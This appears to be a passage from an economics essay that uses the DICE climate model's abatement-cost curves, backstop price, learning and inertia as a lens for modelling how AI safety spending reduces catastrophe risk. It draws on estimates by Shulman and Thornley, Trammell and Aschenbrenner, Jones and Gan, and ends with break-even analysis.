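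DICE models abatement costs top-down, with one smooth function for the whole economy, but its backstop price draws on detailed models of energy technologies. Barrage and Nordhaus took the median marginal cost of reaching net zero emissions from ENGAGE, a study that compared several such models. They used the cost in 2050 because that is the earliest year in which most of the models can reach net zero. They call estimates of the backstop price controversial and acknowledge that theirs is high compared with some estimates for renewables or carbon capture.

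The backstop price sets the height of the cost curve at full abatement but not its shape below that point. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the curvature as an assumption. Barrage and Nordhaus describe the function as estimated and calibrated to studies of abatement costs, but a single exponent can't match every change of slope in an engineering cost curve. If solar power gets cheaper but eliminating the last tons of emissions from aircraft and cement does not, the middle of the curve should fall while the end stays fixed. DICE would need a higher exponent to represent this.

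*Baumol's Climate Disease* (2023) replaces the power function for abatement costs with a logistic approximation to the curve implied by DICE, in order to express costs per ton rather than per percentage of emissions. Two formulas can be interchangeable when both must fit the same cost estimates.

*Modeling myths* (Grubb, Wieners and Yang, 2021) compares DICE's abatement cost curves with McKinsey's. DICE's curves for 2030 look more expensive, partly because the model leaves out some options and assumes that people will adopt money-saving measures without a policy. Over successive versions of DICE, the projected cost of cutting 10 billion tons in 2030 fell by two thirds, then rose again in the 2016 version, while clean energy was getting much cheaper.

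### Costs that fall because of earlier spending

Grubb and colleagues think both kinds of curve underestimated innovation. The average cost of solar power fell to a fifth of its 2010 level within about a decade, and was soon below the 2030 cost that a wide range of institutions had projected in 2011 and 2012. Battery costs fell even faster.

In DICE, the backstop gets cheaper over time regardless of what anyone does, so a planner can save money by waiting. Grubb and colleagues argue that much of the actual decline in cost happened because countries bought the technology. Larger factories, better supply chains and experience all lowered costs. The cost of solar power has fallen by close to 20% with each doubling of installed capacity. At that rate, five doublings cut the cost by two thirds. Germany's early support for renewables cost more than a hundred billion dollars, but it lowered the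 price of solar panels for later buyers.

*Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions* (2018) compares two ways of adding learning to a cost curve: lowering the cost of every ton by the same dollar amount, or by the same percentage. In the safety version, a uniform percentage reduction lowers $K$. Halving $K$ lets a given budget remove 31% more risk, up to the point where none is left.

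Grubb and colleagues also criticize DICE for ignoring inertia. In its cost function, cutting emissions by 80% next year costs the same whether or not a society has made any cuts before. Power plants last for decades, and past energy transitions suggest that the main polluting systems take 20 to 40 years to change. DICE-2023 partly addresses this with a separate rule that the share of emissions prevented can rise by at most 12 percentage points every five years.

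To represent both learning and inertia, Grubb and colleagues split the cost in two:

$$\Lambda = c\left[(1-p)\,\mu^{\theta} + p\,\frac{\hat t^{\,\theta}}{\theta+1}\,\dot\mu^{\theta}\right].$$

Here $c$ is the cost of full abatement in DICE, $\theta$ is the exponent from before, $\dot\mu$ is the speed at which abatement increases, and $\hat t$ is the typical length of a transition. The pliability $p$ is the share of the cost that society pays only during the transition. With $p = 0$ this is the original DICE, and with $p = 1$ clean technology costs no more than fossil fuels once the transition is complete.

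In a steady 30-year transition to zero emissions, with $\hat t$ also at 30 and $c$ held constant, the annual cost under the DICE term rises from zero to $c$ and stays there afterwards. Under the transitional term, it is 28% of $c$ in each of the 30 years and zero afterwards. The total cost during the transition is the same under both terms.

Safety spending could have lasting benefits or need to be repeated. A tool for inspecting the inner workings of AI models might keep reducing risk long after researchers have paid for it, but testing is a recurring cost if each new generation of models must be tested again. The running example covers only a single decade, so it undervalues spending that would also make the next decade safer.

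Learning can be a reason to spend less on abatement at first. Grubb and colleagues discuss a 2000 paper by Goulder and Mathai, who found that when costs fall through research, the best plan cuts emissions less at first and waits for the cheaper technology. When costs fall through use, the best early cuts could be larger or smaller. For AI, this suggests funding research early, but not necessarily adopting the most expensive safeguards right away.

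Inertia can also make it a mistake to buy the cheapest protection first. In a model by Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte that Grubb and colleagues cite, starting with the cheapest measures can make a long-term target more expensive to reach, because the sectors that take longest to change start too late. An international agreement on AI might need an early start for the same reason, even if a dollar spent on testing models brings a larger immediate reduction in risk.

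### How much the choice of curve changes climate policy

*Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming* (Nordhaus, 2018) examines the revisions of DICE since 1992 one at a time. Updating the abatement function changed both the estimated damage from an extra ton of carbon dioxide in 2015 and the projected warming in 2100 by 0%. Revising the damage function raised the damage estimate by 59%. Nordhaus measured both results on a path without new climate policy, where society prevents few emissions and the cost of preventing them hardly matters, so the comparison can't show how the abatement function affects the best policy.

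Glanemann, Willner and Levermann (2020), in *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, tested how abatement costs affect the optimal level of warming. They first gave DICE-2013 a damage function based on observed links between temperature and growth, and the optimal policy limited warming to 2 °C. They then replaced DICE's abatement costs with functions fitted to REMIND, a detailed model of the energy system, for three futures. The median optimal warming was 1.8, 1.9 or 2.0 °C, depending on the future. Uncertainty about damages mattered more, giving a likely range of 1.8 to 3.0 °C.

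Budgets can differ even though these temperatures agree. In the safety version of the curve, a planner facing a 2% risk eliminates it whether $K$ is 3.5 or 7, but doing so costs twice as much when $K$ is 7.

Grubb and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed the structure of the curve. In the original DICE, the planner initially spends 0.055% of GDP on abatement. With full pliability, the planner spends about 0.3%, and warming stays below 2.3 °C instead of reaching 3 °C by 2100. They estimate that pliability affects the best policy about as much as uncertainty over climate damages does. Full pliability is an extreme case. They suggest that the true value lies between 0.5 and 1, but present this as a question for further research.

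Choosing a policy somewhat different from the best one may not cost much. In DICE-2023, the best policy is worth \$120 trillion more than current policy, and the stricter 2 °C policy is worth \$107 trillion more, although its carbon price in 2050 is almost twice the best policy's. Barrage and Nordhaus explain that the total value changes little near its maximum. But they calculate both values with the same abatement function, so the comparison doesn't include the cost of using the wrong function.

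Some modelers now treat the abatement cost curve as uncertain. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) draws the exponent, the backstop price and its rate of decline from ranges instead of fixing them. It also uses two cost structures because nobody knows when or how far society could remove carbon dioxide from the air. As the title indicates, planning for such uncertainties favors faster cuts. The authors used DICE-2016 because they lacked the ranges for the 2023 version, so even in climate economics, uncertainty ranges for a cost curve aren't always available.

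### Why safety work has no price per ton

A ton of carbon dioxide from a steel plant warms the planet as much as a ton from a car. Engineers can therefore compare a new furnace with an electric car by their cost per ton of emissions avoided, and they can check afterwards how much each one cut emissions. AI safety has no such unit. A company can report what it spent on testing a model, but nobody can measure how much the tests lowered the probability of catastrophe.

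The effects of climate projects also add up more easily than those of AI safeguards. If one project cuts emissions by a million tons and another by two million, together they usually cut about three million. The value of an AI safeguard depends on which others are in place, so sorting safety measures by cost doesn't produce a reliable curve, even if someone could estimate each measure's effect on its own.

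DICE's modelers had prices, physical units and decades of data, yet most projections of solar costs were out of date within a few years. If a model of AI risk borrowed DICE's exponent of 2.6, it would have none of that evidence to support it. The backstop is the idea that transfers best, because it requires modelers to estimate one price instead of the whole curve.

### What a backstop for AI would cost

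The closest equivalent of a DICE backstop would be an AI system that delivered the same benefits as the dangerous ones and could not cause a catastrophe. Nobody can estimate the cost of such a system. The DICE backstop can also be an undiscovered technology, but the \$515 comes from models that reach net zero with technologies whose costs engineers have at least tried to estimate.

Society could instead decide not to deploy the dangerous systems. The climate equivalent is closing factories rather than switching them to cleaner fuel. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that, without an implausibly fast switch to clean energy, limiting warming to 1.5 °C would require output to fall by around 75%. Going without advanced AI would be less drastic, since people would keep what they already have but lose the growth AI could bring.

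If AI added one percentage point a year to economic growth, doing without it for ten years would cost an average of 5.7% of GDP a year. At three percentage points, the cost would be 18%. Both are below the expected loss of 20% from a 2% risk, so if nothing else could reduce the risk, not deploying AI would be worthwhile in either case.

Going without AI looks much less attractive when safety work is effective. With an exponential curve and an effectiveness of 1, spending plus remaining expected loss is 4.0, which is less than the cost of going without AI whether AI adds one or three percentage points of growth. If safety work can't reduce half of the risk, the total is 13.3, and going without AI is the better choice at one percentage point of extra growth but not at three. So even if safety research can't reduce risk below some floor, giving up the technology can still serve as a backstop,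 provided it removes the remaining risk.

These sums understate the cost of not deploying AI, because they stop after ten years. Even in the low-growth case, a society that adopted AI after the decade would start with an economy about a tenth smaller than it could have been, and would then face whatever risk remained. The backstop in DICE gets cheaper over time, whereas the annual cost of doing without AI would rise as the missed growth accumulated, from 1% of GDP in the first year to 10% in the tenth.

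A society could also give up only some uses of AI. Suppose that every use carries the same risk and that the uses range evenly in value from zero to some maximum. If society gives up the least valuable uses first, the total cost follows a DICE-shaped curve with an exponent of 2, and the first uses cost almost nothing to give up. If giving up all of them costs 18% of GDP, the planner should give up about 55%, at a cost of 5.5% of GDP. That cost plus the remaining expected loss is 14.5% of GDP, compared with 18% for giving up every use.

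This works only if the danger comes from the uses. If a model could cause a catastrophe during testing or after being stolen, restricting its uses would leave much of the risk in place, and the planner would have to decide whether to build it at all. Cooperation also matters more here than in climate policy. DICE assumes that every country takes part, which Barrage and Nordhaus call highly optimistic, but the other countries' emission cuts still reduce climate damage if one stays out. If one developer builds the dangerous system anyway, the others may have given up its benefits for almost no reduction in risk.

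## What existing estimates say about the shape of the curve

Very few published estimates link a sum of money to a reduction in catastrophe risk. In the most specific one, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley judge that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over a decade would lower that decade's risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this estimate to set the exponent $\beta$ in their hazard function, where the hazard rate is proportional to $(1-s)^\beta$ and $s$ is the share of consumption given up.

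### From $400 billion to an exponent of 87

They first express the money as a share of consumption. The world consumes about $72.5 trillion a year. With 2% growth and a 5% interest rate, ten years of consumption are worth

$$72.5\times\frac{1-e^{-10(0.05-0.02)}}{0.05-0.02} = 626.4$$

trillion dollars today. Giving up $0.4 trillion leaves a fraction 0.99936 of that. A fall of 0.1 points from 1.85% leaves at most 0.946 of the risk. The exponent therefore has to satisfy $0.99936^\beta < 0.946$, or

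$$\beta > \frac{\ln 0.946}{\ln 0.99936} = 86.7.$$

Without rounding, the answer is 87.0. If the curve holds that far, giving up 1% of consumption for a decade removes $1 - 0.99^{87}$, or 58%, of the risk.

The 1.85% is based on what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call Toby Ord's educated guesses. They take no position on it and rely only on the proportional fall of 5.4%. But Shulman and Thornley's judgment is in percentage points, so someone who trusts the 0.1-point fall but doubts the 1.85% gets a different exponent. If the risk is 10%, $\beta$ is about 16, and if it is 0.5%, $\beta$ is about 350.

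Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this exercise can't show whether their functional form is right, but they claim it proves that returns diminish somewhere along the curve, even if the estimate is wrong by up to three orders of magnitude. Their argument is that if giving up 0.064% of consumption removes 5.4% of the risk, then at a constant rate giving up 1.2% would remove all of it, and further spending would have nothing left to remove. This reasoning is sound, but by our calculation it holds only if the estimate overstates the effect by less than about 85-fold, just under two orders of magnitude. If the effect were a thousand times smaller, giving up all consumption at a constant rate would remove less than a tenth of the risk. The argument is also compatible with a slow start, because an S-shaped curve has diminishing returns after its threshold.

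### Jones's baseline on the same scale

Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk from AI, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would then remove 3.3% of the total risk.

| Source of the number | Initial fall in risk per 1% of the economy | Risk removed by 1% for a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley, with $\beta = 87$ | 87% | 58% |
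| Jones's baseline | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, with $\beta = 2$ | 2% | 2.0% |

The middle column shows the slope at zero spending. The first slope is 25 times the second, partly because the two estimates measure spending against different economies. One percent of world consumption for a decade is about $6.3 trillion today, while 1% of US GDP, the economy Jones has in mind, is about $3.1 trillion over the same period. Per dollar spent, the first slope is about 12 times the second.

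The two judgments also cover different risks. Shulman and Thornley's program includes disease monitoring to contain engineered pandemics, while Jones considers only AI. Both judgments could be right if spending reduces pandemic risk more effectively than AI risk.

The elasticity of 0.01 in Jones's rough calculation doesn't establish which slope is more accurate. The elasticity reaches 0.01 on his own curve at a budget of about 0.29% of GDP, far above current spending. It reaches 0.01 on Shulman and Thornley's slope at about 0.011% of world consumption, or roughly $8 billion a year. Someone who finds 0.01 plausible for today's spending is therefore closer to Shulman and Thornley's view than to Jones's baseline.

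None of these numbers is a measurement, including the two halves in Jones's baseline.

### How Gan fits the productivity of safety research

Four 2026 papers by the economist Li Gan share a more detailed model of how safety work lowers the hazard from AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is about promises a regulator can keep, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* is about who should pay for safety computing, and *Agreements Have a Clock* is about pauses agreed between countries. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies the model to competing labs.

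The model covers a takeoff period, which begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge $S$, and the hazard rate is

$$\lambda = (\text{hazard without safety knowledge})\times e^{-S}.$$

Adding 0.69 to $S$ halves every later hazard. When research gets the usual 5% of a lab's computing power, it adds $\sigma$ to $S$ each month, but nobody has measured this productivity.

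Gan infers $\sigma$ from two judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group's worked example puts the risk of losing control of AI at 75% if development runs at full speed. It puts the risk at about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The cumulative hazards are 1.386 and 0.511. Gan treats the second case as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues. Waiting adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, so

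$$0.018 + 1.386\,e^{-12\sigma} = 0.511,$$

which gives $\sigma = 0.086$. A month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and a year removes 64%.

Gan added the pause, and the AI Futures Project didn't say that its safety regime works by giving researchers an extra year. If the same fall in risk took two years of research, productivity would be about half as high. If part of the fall came from companies taking more care with what they already knew, productivity would be lower still. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* acknowledges that this reading makes safety research productive, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* states that the scenario's numbers are not estimates. All four papers use the same value, so their agreement is not independent evidence for it.

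Spending enters through the square-root rule described earlier, which applies to half of the usual learning. After $T$ months at a constant safety share $s$, research has multiplied later hazard by

$$\exp\left[-\frac{\sigma T}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{s}{5\%}}\right)\right].$$

This curve lies between an exponential and a power law. Quadrupling the safety share doubles the local elasticity, whereas an exponential would quadruple it and a power law would leave it unchanged. For a year of research at the usual share, the elasticity is 0.26.

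The model has no prices, so we can convert its results to dollars only very roughly. Doubling the safety share for a year removes 19% of later hazard. By the rough estimate given earlier, the four main AI companies may now spend about $2.2 billion a year on computing for safety, so doubling it would cost another $2.2 billion. At Shulman and Thornley's rate, a 19% cut would cost about $1.5 trillion. Computing budgets will probably be far larger by the takeoff period, but even if they grew a hundredfold, Gan's safety research would still be about seven times as cost-effective.

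### What changes when Gan rebuilds the hazard

An appendix to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* changes the judgments one at a time and refits the productivity each time. The test program raises the safety share from 5% to 14.8% by taking computing power from customers. The funding threshold in the last column is a share of all computing power. If customers could use more than that share after the takeoff period, taking computing power for safety from them sacrifices less than slowing capability research.

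| Change | Fitted productivity | Risk with the program | Funding threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.086 | 57.7% | 63.5% |
| Risk after the pause is 30% | 0.117 | 51.7% | 64.5% |
| Risk after the pause is 50% | 0.060 | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Less of the hazard is state risk | 0.085 | 58.0% | 65.3% |
| More of the hazard is state risk | 0.088 | 57.4% | 61.8% |
| Less of the hazard comes late | 0.094 | 59.1% | 63.2% |
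| More of the hazard comes late | 0.084 | 56.7% | 63.6% |
| Full-speed risk is 25% | 0.086 | 16.3% | 63.5% |

The threshold hardly changes because it depends on ratios of hazards. The fitted productivity changes much more and is most sensitive to the guess about the pause. The remaining risk is also sensitive to that guess, but far more so to the full-speed risk.

Productivity is the same in the last row because Gan keeps the proportional cut in risk the same. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25%, the risk after the pause falls to 10%. The row therefore doesn't show that productivity is independent of the overall risk. If the full-speed risk were 60% and the risk after the pause stayed at 40%, we calculate that productivity would drop to about 0.051.

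Every row also keeps the exponential $e^{-S}$, with knowledge that builds up at a steady rate, so a month of research at a given safety share removes the same fraction of the remaining hazard whether it is the first month or the twentieth. There is no risk floor, and easy discoveries never run out. The appendix therefore tests the curve's inputs but not its basic shape.

A separate exercise in the same paper varies productivity while holding fixed the hazard that would exist without safety knowledge. A nearly identical program, with a safety share of 14.5%, lowers the risk from 75% to 58% at the fitted productivity, from 94% to 88% at half that productivity, and from 98% to 97% at a quarter. These falls look small partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. The cumulative hazard, which has no such limit, falls by 37%, 21% and 12% respectively.

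For the racing labs, the judgments matter more. Gan finds that three competing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, while a common limit on their research would stretch it to 69. The model has to explain why labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and it can't do so if the full-speed risk is below about 12% or the risk after the pause is above about 49%. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%, which is too low for the model to fit. (The surveys don't ask about a full-speed takeoff, so their answers should be lower than Gan's input.)

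### One estimate fits every curve

Shulman and Thornley's judgment supplies a starting risk and one later point. Any of the usual forms can pass through both:

| Curve | $0.4 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $4 trillion | $40 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.75% | 1.66% | 1.06% | 0.01% |
| Exponential, half removable | 1.75% | 1.66% | 1.22% | 0.93% |
| Shifted power law, $a = 1$ | 1.75% | 1.66% | 1.18% | 0.28% |
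| Logistic, threshold at $1.9 trillion | 1.75% | 1.61% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| Floor at 1.75% | 1.75% | 1.75% | 1.75% | 1.75% |

A second estimate at $0.8 trillion would barely help to distinguish the first three curves, which differ there by less than 0.01 percentage points. An estimate at $4 trillion would test the exponential, under which ten times the money removes 43% of the risk. If the risk falls by less than that, each dollar's proportional effect is shrinking, as it does with a floor or a power law. If the risk falls by more, the effect is growing, as it does below a threshold. To tell a floor from a power law, the planner needs a third estimate at a still larger budget.

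Jones's baseline assumes that spending a year's US GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove a quarter of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that Shulman and Thornley were describing the same danger. On an exponential curve fitted to their $400 billion estimate, $31 trillion would remove 99% of the risk, which is inconsistent with Jones's baseline. Both estimates fit either an exponential with a floor at three quarters of the risk or a shifted power law whose elasticity never exceeds 0.06.

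In the running example, with a 2% risk and a loss of 100 years of GDP, these are the best budgets:

| Evidence used | Curve | Best budget (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley only | Exponential | 5.0 |
| Jones's baseline only | Exponential, half removable | 0 |
| Both | Exponential, three quarters irremovable | 1.2 |
| Both | Shifted power law | 1.0 |

When both judgments are used, the floor and power-law forms lead to almost the same budget, because the two points leave little room for the curves to differ. We wouldn't recommend spending 1% of GDP on this basis, since the judgments come from different people thinking about different dangers. But adding one estimate, at a budget far from the first, narrowed the answer far more than a better formula could have.

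### What better estimates would look like

A useful survey would ask the same experts to estimate the risk from one danger, over one period, at several budgets, such as $4 billion, $40 billion, $400 billion and $4 trillion over ten years. It would specify who spends the money and on what. The ratios between each expert's answers would matter more than the answers themselves, because the ratios show the curvature.

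The survey should also fit a curve to each expert's answers before averaging. Suppose one expert believes that every trillion dollars halves the remaining risk, and another believes that money does nothing. Averaging their estimates of the remaining risk implies that the first trillion removes 25% of the risk and the second removes 17% of what is left. The percentage falls even though each expert believes it is constant, for the same reason that uncertainty about effectiveness turns an exponential into a power law.

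Researchers could study part of the problem in the laboratory by applying the same safety method with one, ten and a hundred times the computing power and plotting the failure rate on a logarithmic scale, as engineers once did with storm tides. A straight line against spending would support an exponential over that range. But these tests would measure how often a safeguard fails in the laboratory, which may not track catastrophe risk if an AI system behaves differently elsewhere.

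Historical data are a less promising source of estimates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the share of consumption given up for safety has only grown as technology has advanced. If risk also grew, comparing it with past spending would make safety work appear to increase risk.

### Asking what would be good enough

In a break-even analysis, the planner calculates how much a program would have to lower the risk to be worth its cost, rather than estimating how much it actually lowers it. In the running example, where a catastrophe costs 100 years of GDP, each 1% of GDP spent per year has to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. A $400 billion program, about 0.13% of US GDP a year, has to lower it by 0.013 points. Shulman and Thornley's figure is nearly eight times that, so the program would still be worth its cost if the true reduction were several times smaller than theirs.

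This approach needs neither an effectiveness estimate nor a choice of curve, because only the total reduction in risk matters. Someone still has to judge whether the required reduction is plausible, but answering yes or no is easier than estimating a number.

A safety program can pass a cost-benefit test and still be the wrong size, because the test only compares it with doing nothing. Suppose risk falls exponentially with spending, at Shulman and Thornley's rate. Spending 15% of GDP a year then removes almost all of a 2% risk and reduces the expected loss by 20% of GDP, so the program passes. But the best budget is 5.0% of GDP, which would leave society much better off than the larger program.

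To choose the size of the budget, the planner has to apply the test to the last dollar, and the result again depends on the shape of the curve. Under an exponential, as shown earlier, a 3% budget is optimal when effectiveness is 0.06 and also when it is 1, so no single minimum effectiveness justifies that budget.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes a similar calculation for a regulator's promise instead of a budget. The minimum productivity is 0.57 times the fitted value, and at 0.69 times that value the regulator can certainly keep the promise. At the usual safety share, these productivities cut later hazard by about 4.8% and 5.8% a month. The thresholds stay the same when the full-speed risk is lower, but only because the paper lowers the permitted hazard in proportion.

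Break-even analysis also needs a starting risk, since no program can remove more risk than there is. A budget of 1% of US GDP a year removes 35% of the risk if Shulman and Thornley's rate continues, and 3.3% in Jones's baseline. The program therefore breaks even at a starting risk of 0.3% on Shulman and Thornley's numbers and 3% on Jones's. The two estimates disagree about whether the program is worth funding only when the risk is between those thresholds, so a better estimate of effectiveness would affect the decision only in that range. Both of their starting risks, 1.85% and 1% respectively, fall within it. If a catastrophe costs only 10 years of GDP, the range runs from about 3% to 30%.
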